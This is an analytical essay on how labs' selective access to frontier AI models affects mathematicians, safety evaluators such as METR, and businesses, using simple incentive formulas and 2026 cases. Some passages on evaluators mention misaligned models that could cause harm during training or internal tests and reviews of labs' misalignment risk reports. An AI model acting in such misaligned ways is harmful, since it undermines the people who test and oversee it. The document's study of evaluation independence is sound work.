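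Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on a 940-page manuscript containing a different possible proof related to the Riemann hypothesis. It was announced hurriedly on the same day as Alpöge's, and Mowshowitz reports that by Masullo's own account it is far from ready. It could still be valuable, particularly if people can read it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge released no conventional paper with the code and put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly.

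Priority also matters in explaining proofs, because people will earn more of their credit that way as models find more of the proofs. A lab that shows a proof to chosen people early decides who gets to explain it first. Everyone saw the July counterexample at the same time, but in October Anthropic approached two researchers before the rest of their field knew the proof existed, which upset some of the others.

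Fear of losing a race can also make researchers more secretive. *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) quotes 권현우, a doctoral student at Brown University, who had heard that OpenAI picked up rumors at a conference about someone's research, solved the problem with an internal model, and offered the researcher co-authorship. The researcher reportedly refused at once. This is hearsay about an unnamed person and can't support a charge against OpenAI. But anyone who believes the story has a good reason to stop discussing unfinished work, and other researchers then lose those discussions.

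Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to the first person to solve a hard problem. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he compares this disruption to what happened with finding one's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and now takes no skill. If mathematicians cared less about who was first, outsiders would lose less by coming second. But this wouldn't help anyone looking for a job until hiring committees changed their habits too.

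### Choosing problems to suit the models

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) appeared on June 2, a week before Fable 5. Sixteen scholars wrote it after a conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The scholars warn that hiring, funding and recognition may come to reward using AI for its own sake and working on the sort of problems AI can address. They think this would disadvantage "researchers who do not have access to the technologies", as well as those who won't use tools from companies whose values they reject. They also worry that people will choose questions because a machine can handle them, over questions that experts would judge more important.

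Public models draw outside researchers toward problems with checkable answers, because the models do best on those. When a lab keeps a better model to itself, however, outsiders avoid the most famous of these problems because the lab may solve them first.

Suppose a researcher outside the labs can choose among three problems: a famous conjecture worth 10 to their career; a slower, more conceptual question worth 6; and a minor conjecture worth 4 that no lab will bother with and a public model can settle in an afternoon. Only the first person to solve a problem gets credit. If a competing insider is nine times as fast on the famous conjecture but no faster on the conceptual question, the outsider has a 10% chance of being first on the conjecture and a 50% chance on the question, so they are worth 1 and 3 on average. Choosing the conceptual question over the famous conjecture may be good for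 mathematics, but the outsider does better with the minor conjecture, which is worth nearly 4 if they are almost certain to be first.

There is some sign that people are taking that third option. 엄상일, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told 정 that people without mathematical training are writing more and more papers in which they use a model to produce a counterexample to some small problem. He also worries about researchers who set a model on a large batch of problems and report only the few it solves. This is one expert's impression and isn't based on a count. The three results in the table can't show a shift either, because proofs that people can date and check are the easiest results to compare.

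The labs also didn't create the underlying incentive. In the other reply that Proofs and Prompts published, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues that universities have long judged people by their lists of papers. Doğan writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. An outsider who uses a public model to write ten small papers is responding to rules that universities set.

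### Depending on a company

According to Alper and colleagues, one of the values of mathematics is that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. The Riemann proof mostly meets that standard. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reports using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to check all 175,187 of the proof's modules. An outsider was using Anthropic's product to check a proof by an Anthropic employee. But programs separate from Claude accepted or rejected each step, so the verdict doesn't depend on trusting Claude.

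Finding new results can involve much deeper dependence. On July 28, nine days after the Jacobian counterexample, Anthropic published two results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. One attacked a digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other improved an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Both came from Claude Mythos, which was not publicly available, as Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, notes. Cryptographers gain confidence in a scheme when the best attackers have tried to break it and failed. If the best attacker is an internal model, the designer of a new scheme needs a company's help to get a convincing test. (Safety evaluators have a sharper version of this problem, because the model itself is what they study.)

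The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the hidden limits on it showed that even a public model can be unreliable for a project that takes years. A doctoral student whose model is withdrawn or limited can switch topics, but may lose months of work.

Some mathematicians think the companies want this dependence. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, a letter written for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, accuses the leading American labs of wanting to privatize scientific inquiry and sell it back as "science-as-a-service". The letter gives little evidence of the companies' intentions, and they have released many of their results for free. The worry that researchers will have little bargaining power is easier to support. Alper and colleagues point out that universities are short of money, which encourages mathematicians to work with technology companies "on asymmetric terms".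 A professor who needs the model and has no lawyer will probably accept the terms the company offers.

### Losing teachers

The most relevant earlier evidence on teaching is *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, in which Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin linked AI professors' departures to fewer startups among students. They compared students at universities that had lost different numbers of these professors. The effect was significant when the professors who left had tenure, worked at top universities, or specialized in deep learning, the method behind today's models.

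Gofman and Jin's results best fit the explanation that professors' departures left future founders knowing less about AI. They also tested whether a struggling city or university might cause both the departures and the drop in founders, and found this unlikely.

The study ends before exclusive access to a model could have attracted anyone, so it measures the harm from departures, not their cause. Founding a company is also very different from proving a theorem. But Waldinger's findings on German mathematics students suggest that the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. A professor who takes two years' leave from a university doesn't teach there during that time, even if there is no lock-in and the professor returns on schedule.

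Public models may harm students' training in a different way. 권 argues that beginners learn by getting stuck on exercises, and that a model offering one quick answer deprives them of the struggle and of other possible solutions. That harm comes from wide access, so giving students the internal models could make it worse. Gualtieri, who like 권 offers no data, is more hopeful and thinks students will absorb the new tools and use them to reach greater insights.

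### What mathematicians have asked for

The Leiden declaration treats access partly as a matter of public investment. It calls for public computing infrastructure and for university-based, national or international laboratories for automated mathematics that are independent of industry. It also asks institutions to provide legal representation to mathematicians who collaborate with companies. It says individuals should consider whether smaller or non-proprietary tools would do, and whether keeping to the field's values is worth delayed results. Accepting a delay is easier for a tenured professor than for a postdoc whose contract ends in a year.

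Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) made a different complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote on September 11 that companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a means to understanding. They said companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write proper papers or cite earlier work, which may break the chain by which mathematicians pass ideas to one another. The medallists don't mention who can use which model, though they do say that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology.

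Releasing every internal model would therefore address a large part of the Leiden group's concern about access but almost none of the medallists' concern. It might even add to the many hasty solutions already appearing. Doğan thinks the medallists' central point is naive because nobody should have expected corporations to share mathematicians' goals. Doğan also thinks the medallists missed a chance to press universities to change what they reward.

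OpenAI's response to the medallists led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), announced on September 21. Martin Hairer, a member who had signed the medallists' statement, says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the nine members are independent of OpenAI and every other frontier lab. They are unpaid, nobody else takes part in their discussions, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their technical and legal support. They have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from what he calls the obvious confidentiality requirements.

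OpenAI contacted some of the group's members at the outset, which gives it some influence over who advises it, even if it has none over the advice. Hairer acknowledges that the nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that labs can ignore their recommendations. He also expects companies to present the advice in whatever way suits them. He joined because it would be hard to complain about the labs' poor scholarship after refusing to tell them how to do better. In a comment under the post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the companies needed the advice, since they could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards.

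### Which outsiders get help

Many researchers outside the labs have gained a great deal from public models. Allison (2026) reports in *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* that Miek Messerschmidt, a senior lecturer in Johannesburg, gave Claude a problem he had been unable to solve. It produced a solution within 30 minutes, which left him relieved and disconcerted. In Rome, the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck for a couple of years on a problem about how disordered materials suddenly turn rigid. Claude's attempt was full of errors but contained an idea that led them to a simple answer, as Lee (2026) reports in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*.

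People with few expert colleagues nearby probably gain the most from better public models. A lecturer in Johannesburg can fall further behind Anthropic's staff over a year and still do better mathematics than ever. The wider gap is a loss if the lecturer needs to solve problems before anyone else does, but not if they only want to solve them.

Labs also share what their models find. Number theorists have proved many theorems that hold only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Alpöge's proof made those theorems unconditional for everyone. October's result was less welcome because it refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems had no algorithm much faster than the known ones. Those arguments no longer hold. Outsiders got both results for free, but a published result doesn't let them ask the model their own questions.

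The labs do involve a few outsiders in their work. Anthropic chose Alman and Vassilevska Williams to examine its October proof. OpenAI recruited three academics to run a human review after it announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another central assumption in computer science. They took no payment and signed no nondisclosure agreement, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), which cites the journal *Science*. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, collaborated with Alpöge on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November the two announced a stronger solution than the one OpenAI had released in September.

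The companies had good reason to pick specialists, since few others could have judged or improved these proofs. But all of these academics except Buckmaster were working on a result that a company had chosen to pursue. A lab can only invite people it knows about, and it usually invites them after its model has an answer. A student with a promising idea but no solution needs help earlier. Akmal was in that position in 2023, and nobody at a lab had any reason to know that his notes existed.

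## How dependence on access can quiet evaluators and critics

A lab that chooses which outsiders can use its models can also withdraw that access. Anyone who needs the lab's next model therefore has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody at the lab has ever asked for favorable treatment. This matters most when the outsider's job is to find fault with the lab.

### The price of one criticism

Suppose a safety evaluator values access to each new model at 10, in whatever units it uses to value its research. The lab decides again with every model, and the arrangement has a 90% chance of surviving each decision. On average the evaluator can expect nine more models, so its future access is worth 90. It now has a criticism to publish, and thinks that publishing would create a 10% chance of losing that access. It gains by publishing when

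value of the criticism > added chance of losing access × value of future access

Suppose an evaluator publishes a finding only if it is worth more than 9. It publishes a serious finding worth 20 and keeps quiet about a minor one worth 5. Ten minor findings would be worth 50 together, but the evaluator considers each one alone and so withholds them all. An evaluator can therefore have a record of harsh public findings and still have held back many smaller ones.

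The formula uses the evaluator's belief about retaliation, so the public loses the same criticism even if the evaluator is wrong to think the lab might retaliate. A wider access gap makes this worse. If access to each model becomes worth 30, the expected loss from criticizing the lab rises to 27, and the evaluator now also withholds the finding worth 20. The incentive is perverse because the evaluator counts only its own gains and losses, and a minor finding worth 5 to the evaluator might be worth 200 to the public.

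Evaluators also have incentives to speak up. A lab that dropped a well-known evaluator just after a harsh report would look guilty, so the true risk of being dropped may be far below 10%. Evaluators also earn their reputations, and sometimes donations, by being frank. A small group that few journalists have heard of has less protection, since a lab can quietly hinder it by answering its emails late.

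Observers can't see the criticism an evaluator withholds. If one evaluator finds problems in 30% of models and reports them all, while another finds problems in 60% and reports half, their public records look the same.

### Safety evaluators

In July 2026, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give evaluators access to private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

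Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and hit its usage cap before they can finish. Chan attributed these problems to the voluntary arrangement. An evaluator with a right to two weeks could insist on that time, while one that relies on goodwill has to decide whether complaining is worth it. But labs are also releasing models faster and tests need more computing power, which would make evaluators' work harder even if they had guaranteed access. Chan's remarks are good evidence of how the relationship feels to evaluators, but much weaker evidence that any lab punishes critics.

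Evaluators may soon depend even more on labs' goodwill. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, so testing it just before release is too late. If he is right, evaluators will need access to unreleased models, and labs have more discretion over access to those than over access to anything they sell.

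A public discussion in mid-2026 showed how hard it can be to learn what access evaluators have. Anthropic had limited Fable's help with AI research, and people asked whether evaluators had a version without those limits. One reply said Apollo did not. A METR staff member knew of no public statement about METR's access, except for models it had already publicly evaluated. The staff member added that always working under Fable's limits would badly hurt METR's ability to measure AI research. When asked whether METR barred staff from discussing its access, the staff member said they could probably share some things but did not remember the exact policy.

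Some participants suggested reasons for an evaluator to keep special access quiet, including that disclosing it might bring labs more requests for access. Others objected that safety groups were making the labs' arguments for them, and I think they had a point. A lab can easily refuse a request, and nobody in the discussion reported that Anthropic had asked for silence. If evaluators stay quiet to spare a lab the trouble of refusing people, the lab doesn't need to pressure them.

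METR's reticence also has an ordinary explanation. METR (2026) describes confidentiality rules with six levels of secrecy, which protect its non-public access, relationships with labs and funding, among other things. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Labs would be very unlikely to share such models with an evaluator that leaked. METR has also disclosed good access, stating publicly that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. One METR researcher, who doesn't run evaluations, guessed that METR could also complain publicly about a refusal, usually in its report on the model. The same discussion included the remark that METR is not very adversarial with labs from day to day, and has options it doesn't use or ask for.

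### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Readers can more easily see a lab's influence when the lab edits a finished report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR kept the right to tell readers about redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. At the top of the report, METR stated that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

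METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it struggled to describe some redactions without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz points out that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers have to take that largely on trust.

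Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. That is plausible, because METR had seen data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power each used, all of which would be useful to rivals. Outsiders can't check whether every redaction fits that description, and METR, which can, has to agree on terms with Anthropic for its next visit.

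The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks earlier, argued that readers must trust evaluators not to lie but should not also have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The November report falls well short of this standard. Cotra thought METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face hack came close, since a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as its investigators.

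METR has worked under several sets of terms. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organization redacted from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The third earlier example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), which METR published in October.

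| Assessment | What the company could do | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 (Sato) | Review the text before publication | Details of a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, context on an interim report |
| Four companies, early 2026 (METR) | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose | Nothing important, except where the report notes it |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
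| Research acceleration, November 2026 (METR) | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have blocked entirely. That review drew only on the company's internal risk report, while the November team spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic. How much a lab removes seems to depend more on how sensitive the material is than on how much power the agreement gives the lab. Evaluators with deeper access may therefore learn more but be able to disclose a smaller share of it.

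### Early users

Besides evaluators, labs give unreleased models to people such as developers and writers who post their impressions. The concern that dependence on access may quiet their criticism rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

A lab's early testers can become mostly favorable without anyone softening a review. Suppose a lab gives a model early to 50 enthusiasts and 50 skeptics, then invites back 90% of the enthusiasts and 60% of the skeptics at each later launch. After three more launches, about 36 enthusiasts and 11 skeptics remain, so enthusiasts make up 77% of the group. The lab might not intend this. It could invite the people who used the last model most, and they would tend to be the ones who liked it. Testers who notice the pattern then have a reason to sound enthusiastic.

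Public release corrects much of this problem, because thousands of paying customers can contradict a flattering review within days. A restricted model lacks that check. While only Glasswing members could use Mythos, the people best placed to judge it also relied on Anthropic for help protecting their own software.

### Academics the labs hire, or might hire

An academic who joins a lab depends on it for a salary as well as access to its models. In the July article on Google's and Anthropic's new economists, Tiku reports that several people worry about what such hires can say. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization that studies AI's effect on workers, expected the three professors to push to make more data public. But she said it would be a loss if they could not speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust.

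Brad Carson, a former university president, made the most specific allegation. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish. He compared this to working for Exxon, which would not let an employee write whatever they liked about climate change. Carson declined to name the companies, so nobody can check the claim or judge the papers' quality. He also chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, which gives him contacts in the industry and interests of his own.

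The pressure may affect even people who never take such a job. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that the prospect of being hired can narrow what researchers study and recommend. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on the floor had some idea of a future working for Anthropic.

Even a small career risk can be enough to discourage criticism. Suppose a doctoral student has a 20% chance of getting a lab job that would be worth \$1 million more than the alternative over several years. If the student thinks a critical paper would reduce that chance to 18%, writing it has an expected cost of \$20,000. A student who had already ruled out lab jobs would lose nothing. Casper wrote in May that he would never work for a Big Tech company. He said he was prompted by a friend on Capitol Hill, who claimed that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry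 affiliation. If the friend is right, critics who stay independent may have less influence.

The companies say their research helps society prepare. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's internal think tank, has said this work gives everyone better data, including when the results reflect badly on AI. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, argues that publishing quickly helps policymakers act in time. Google's spokesperson said decision makers need more research and data, which is true but doesn't address whether its economists can publish results the company dislikes. A report Google published in July found that AI was helping workers, not replacing them. That may be correct, but readers can't judge how much weight to give it without knowing whether Google would have published the opposite finding.

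Academics on leave from a university risk less if they lose an argument with a lab than people who have resigned a post or never had one.

### Findings the labs would not have chosen

Evaluators have repeatedly published conclusions that labs would not want. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and framing, among other problems, and thought the results were of little use for judging the overall risk. In October, while Anthropic held a veto, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from misaligned models was probably low, but judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. After the company's feedback, they made only small changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions.

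METR also disclosed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. In the public version, Anthropic said its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was not false. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider without access could not have made that correction, and an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have left it out.

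These examples make it hard to believe that METR avoids serious criticism to protect its access, but they don't show whether it holds back smaller complaints, which are the ones the formula predicts would disappear. For its early 2026 assessment, METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control over that report. Someone who could read both kinds of report would see what METR left out, though much of it might be legitimately confidential.

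An evaluator that refused all redactions would probably see much less. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions in the November report, but he still credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation and thought the report was worth having despite them. I agree, provided readers treat its conclusions as the judgment of people who saw evidence that readers can't check themselves.

### What would weaken the dependence

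A right to access would be the most direct way to reduce the risk of speaking out, because a lab could not withdraw it in response to a bad review. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act is a step toward such a right. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. "Where appropriate" leaves the company room to refuse. Even a firm right would cover only what a rule can specify. METR's November work also relied on staff interviews and internal analyses, and a resentful company could obey the rule while being slow and unhelpful.

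Labs have legitimate reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists risks such as model theft and stolen login details, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It proposes standard levels of access with matching security requirements. Google supported the project, an example of how much evaluation work depends on the companies. Published levels would help evaluators as well as labs, because a lab that had to say which requirement an evaluator failed to meet would find it harder to pass off annoyance as a security concern.

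Evaluators could also publish their terms of access with each report, including which version of the model they used, for how long, under what limits, and who could redact the results. Readers could then notice if a lab's terms got worse after a harsh report. METR already publishes its terms for redactions. Publishing the terms for model access would have answered most of the questions people asked about Fable, though evaluators might need to wait until a model was public.

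Money is a smaller problem for METR than for an evaluator that labs pay, because METR runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. Labs have still given it free tokens as well as access, and those tokens become a larger subsidy as tests grow more expensive. Donors could pay for the tokens instead, which would let an evaluator test public models without a lab's help, but they could not buy access to a model that a lab keeps internal.

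Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to maintain when evaluators work inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied METR's team with equipment and workspace as well as the internal tools. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. Using several evaluators is likely to catch more problems than using one, but it also makes each one easier to replace, and a lab could gradually give more work to the most lenient. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish their evidence and methods so that other scientists can spot a weak investigation.

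When evaluators can't publish the evidence, someone independent of both the evaluator and the company could read the unredacted report and say whether the redactions hide anything unfavorable. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill, but lawmakers would need technical staff who could interpret the report and whom the company could trust not to leak it.

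## Effects on businesses and workers without the best models

Most companies that use AI want to write software, answer customers or design products more cheaply than their competitors, not test a lab's models or criticize the lab. If a lab gives a competitor a better model first, a company may lose sales before it can buy the same one.

### What a delay costs

Suppose better models multiply each worker's output by G every year. A firm that always gets each model L years after its rival has the productivity its rival had L years earlier, so

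rival's productivity ÷ late firm's productivity = G^L

For a three-month lag, L is 0.25. The rival is then about 19% ahead if G is 2, and 41% ahead if G is 4. Both rates are far higher than any ordinary economy has reached. US output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, and at that rate a three-month lag puts the rival 0.5% ahead.

The formula assumes that both firms put each model to full use on the day they get it, that AI speeds up all their work equally, and that the firms are otherwise identical. Relaxing these assumptions usually shrinks the lead. If AI helps with only a fifth of the work, a rival that is 19% faster at that fifth is about 3% faster overall.

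Slow adoption matters mostly because it lowers G. Models might become four times as useful each year, but firms have to retrain staff and rebuild their processes before they benefit. If their output grows by only 20% a year, G is 1.2 and a three-month lag reduces that output by less than 5%.

Adoption time can also use up part of the head start:

effective lag = release lag + late firm's adoption time − early firm's adoption time

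If both firms need six months to get a model working, the late one is still three months behind. But early users often struggle with problems that suppliers have solved by the time later users get access. If the late firm needs only four months, it is effectively one month behind, and with a G of 2 its rival's lead falls from 19% to 6%.

### Who got early access in 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in early April, giving partners an early version of Mythos. Most of the launch partners listed in *Project Glasswing* were large technology companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they also included the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic committed up to \$100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)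 announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to around 20 companies whose participation the US government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises" and others who need them. OpenAI released the model widely on July 9.

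Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity teams. It planned to add others through its Fairwind program, which has more than 650 partners (Cornelißen, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Developers, businesses and consumers got the model on November 10 (Google, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). The wait was longer for the previous model, Argon. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, was already using Argon to find security flaws on August 19, but the public didn't get it until October 13.

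The formula gives a rough idea of what these head starts would be worth if the same firms always got them.

| Early users | Head start over the public | Lead if G is 2 | Lead if G is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT-5.6 customers | 13 days | 2.5% | 5% |
| First Carbon users | Up to 13 days | 2.5% | 5% |
| Wiz, with Argon | At least 55 days | 11% | 23% |
| First Glasswing members, until Fable 5 | About nine weeks | 13% | 27% |

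The figure in the Glasswing row could be too low for security work, because Fable 5 routed risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Members therefore kept part of their advantage after the public release. For most other work, the 13-day waits look too short to matter much, since few large companies can change how they operate in two weeks.

### Defensive reasons and commercial advantage

Letting some organizations go first made sense defensively, because a model that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and the owners of important software needed time to fix their code. Anthropic reports that Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Many of the benefits also reach outsiders. When Amazon or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, every company that runs their software is safer, including the members' competitors.

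Choosing members by how many people an attack would hurt tends to select large, established companies. JPMorganChase got a model that a small bank could not buy, and this would have happened even if Anthropic had no wish to favor big banks. A start-up has no chance of qualifying if nobody relies on its software yet. Konwinski calls this a "permissioned frontier" and argues that the internet produced so many new companies because entrepreneurs didn't have to negotiate for permission to build on it.

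How much commercial advantage a company gains from defensive access depends on what it may do with the model. Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners may give the cybersecurity model only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and can't share or resell access. A telephone company that follows those rules gets safer systems but can't use the model to design a cheaper phone plan.

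Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, so it is harder to confine to defense. The company's list of defensive uses includes rewriting old software in languages that prevent common memory errors. That makes the software safer, but a competitor without the model would have to pay programmers to do the same work. The GPT-5.6 preview was even further from a purely defensive program. OpenAI offered the model through its ordinary developer interface and its coding tool, and advertised improvements in programming and biology. The government had wanted time to test the model's security, which is a reason to delay a release but not to help those 20 companies.

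Early access probably gave some firms a commercial advantage that the defensive purpose didn't require. Measuring the advantage would take sales or cost figures for members and for similar companies that had to wait.

### How favored customers could pull ahead

A small productivity lead can produce a much larger lead in sales, because customers move to the cheaper firm. Economists describe how readily they switch with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If two firms pass on all their savings in lower prices, then in a standard model

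sales ratio = productivity ratio^(σ − 1)

With a σ of 5, a firm that is 19% more productive than its rival sells twice as much, and one that is 2.5% more productive sells about 10% more. Contracts and habit slow customers' switching, so a brief lead may end before many of them have moved.

Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues (2020) studied the results of this process in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. They found that sales in US industries had become more concentrated since the early 1980s, and that workers' share of income fell most in the industries that concentrated most. The share fell mainly because sales moved to "superstar" firms that already spent relatively little of their revenue on wages, while the typical firm did not cut its workers' share much. Productivity also tended to grow faster in concentrating industries, which suggests that efficient firms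 were winning customers and not just shutting competitors out.

That supports the link between a productivity lead and market share, but the data predate businesses' use of large language models. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) similarly finds that the top firms are taking a growing share of hires in the market for AI workers. This may help those firms use new models sooner, whether or not they get early access.

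Better AI models may not make firms bigger. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms whose preferred size depends on how well their members coordinate. Making the members more competent doesn't change that size if the mix of members stays the same. A firm with early access to a better AI model could then produce more without growing much larger, unless the AI was also better at coordinating people and other AI agents. The paper presents this as theory, not as a forecast.

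### When the supplier is also a competitor

A lab can also enter its customers' markets. Anthropic sells Claude to the makers of coding tools such as Cursor and Replit, and competes with them through its own tool, Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) put Claude Code's share of the market for AI programming tools at 54% and found no public evidence, as of April, that Anthropic favored it. But Anthropic may have a growing incentive to do so.

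Suppose a lab earns \$40 a month from each person who uses a start-up's coding tool, because the tool runs on the lab's model. It earns \$100 from each person who uses its own tool. The lab now keeps its best model for its own tool, and 300 people leave the start-up. If 200 of them move to the lab's tool and 100 choose one that runs on another lab's model, the lab's monthly profit changes by

200 × \$60 − 100 × \$40 = +\$8,000

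If only 100 move to the lab's tool and 200 go elsewhere, the change is

100 × \$60 − 200 × \$40 = −\$2,000

Besanson derives a more general version of this condition. A lab gains more by favoring its own product when that product is very profitable and model quality matters a lot to its users. It gains less when it charges more for access to the model, or when customers can easily leave. Of the four companies Besanson ranks, Google has the strongest incentive because it can put its models into so many of its own products. The ranking rests partly on assumed values, so it can help identify where to look for favoritism but isn't evidence that any exists.

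Google has at least given its own teams first use of its models. Its Chrome team reported that Carbon was more than ten times better than another lab's large model at writing high-quality security patches (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Companies with competing browsers could not yet buy Carbon. It is natural for a company to test a model on its own software, and safer browsers are good for everyone, but the same practice would look less innocent in advertising or office software.

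Withholding a model class may hurt a business customer more than slow service would. A start-up can work around slow responses, but engineering can't give it a model that the lab won't sell. Besanson measures this by multiplying the capability gap between the restricted and public models by the share of paying customers whom the lab excludes. For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, the gap was perhaps 0.25 to 0.40 and the excluded share about 0.95, which gives 0.24 to 0.38. When a lab sells its best model to everyone, the result is zero. Besanson also accepts that restricting a dangerous model can leave society better off, even if the lab profits from the restriction.

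The weakness in this argument is that it assumes a single supplier. A lab can profit from a withheld model only until another lab sells one as good. In June, less than three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws and used about a third as many output tokens.

Customers can also benefit when a lab enters a market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, note that one company can charge less than two companies that each add a profit margin. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a firm that owns its model has more reason to adapt it to customers' needs because it pays no license fee. But if the firm must always use its own model, it can't switch when a competitor's would suit its customers better.

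A bigger danger is that one lab gets so far ahead that its rivals no longer limit it. Korinek, who has since joined Anthropic, and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the lab with the best internal models improves its next ones fastest. Such a lab could enter many industries at once, and its customers would have no comparable supplier. Korinek and Vipra treat this as a possibility that depends on further progress not becoming too difficult too quickly.

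### Cheaper and open-weight models

How much a business loses by waiting for a model depends on how much worse its best alternative is. When Google restricted Carbon in October, the best alternatives were nearly as good. Constantin gives Carbon's score on one combined index as 59, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Most companies that could not get Carbon for 13 days therefore lost little, except perhaps in security work, where Carbon was especially strong.

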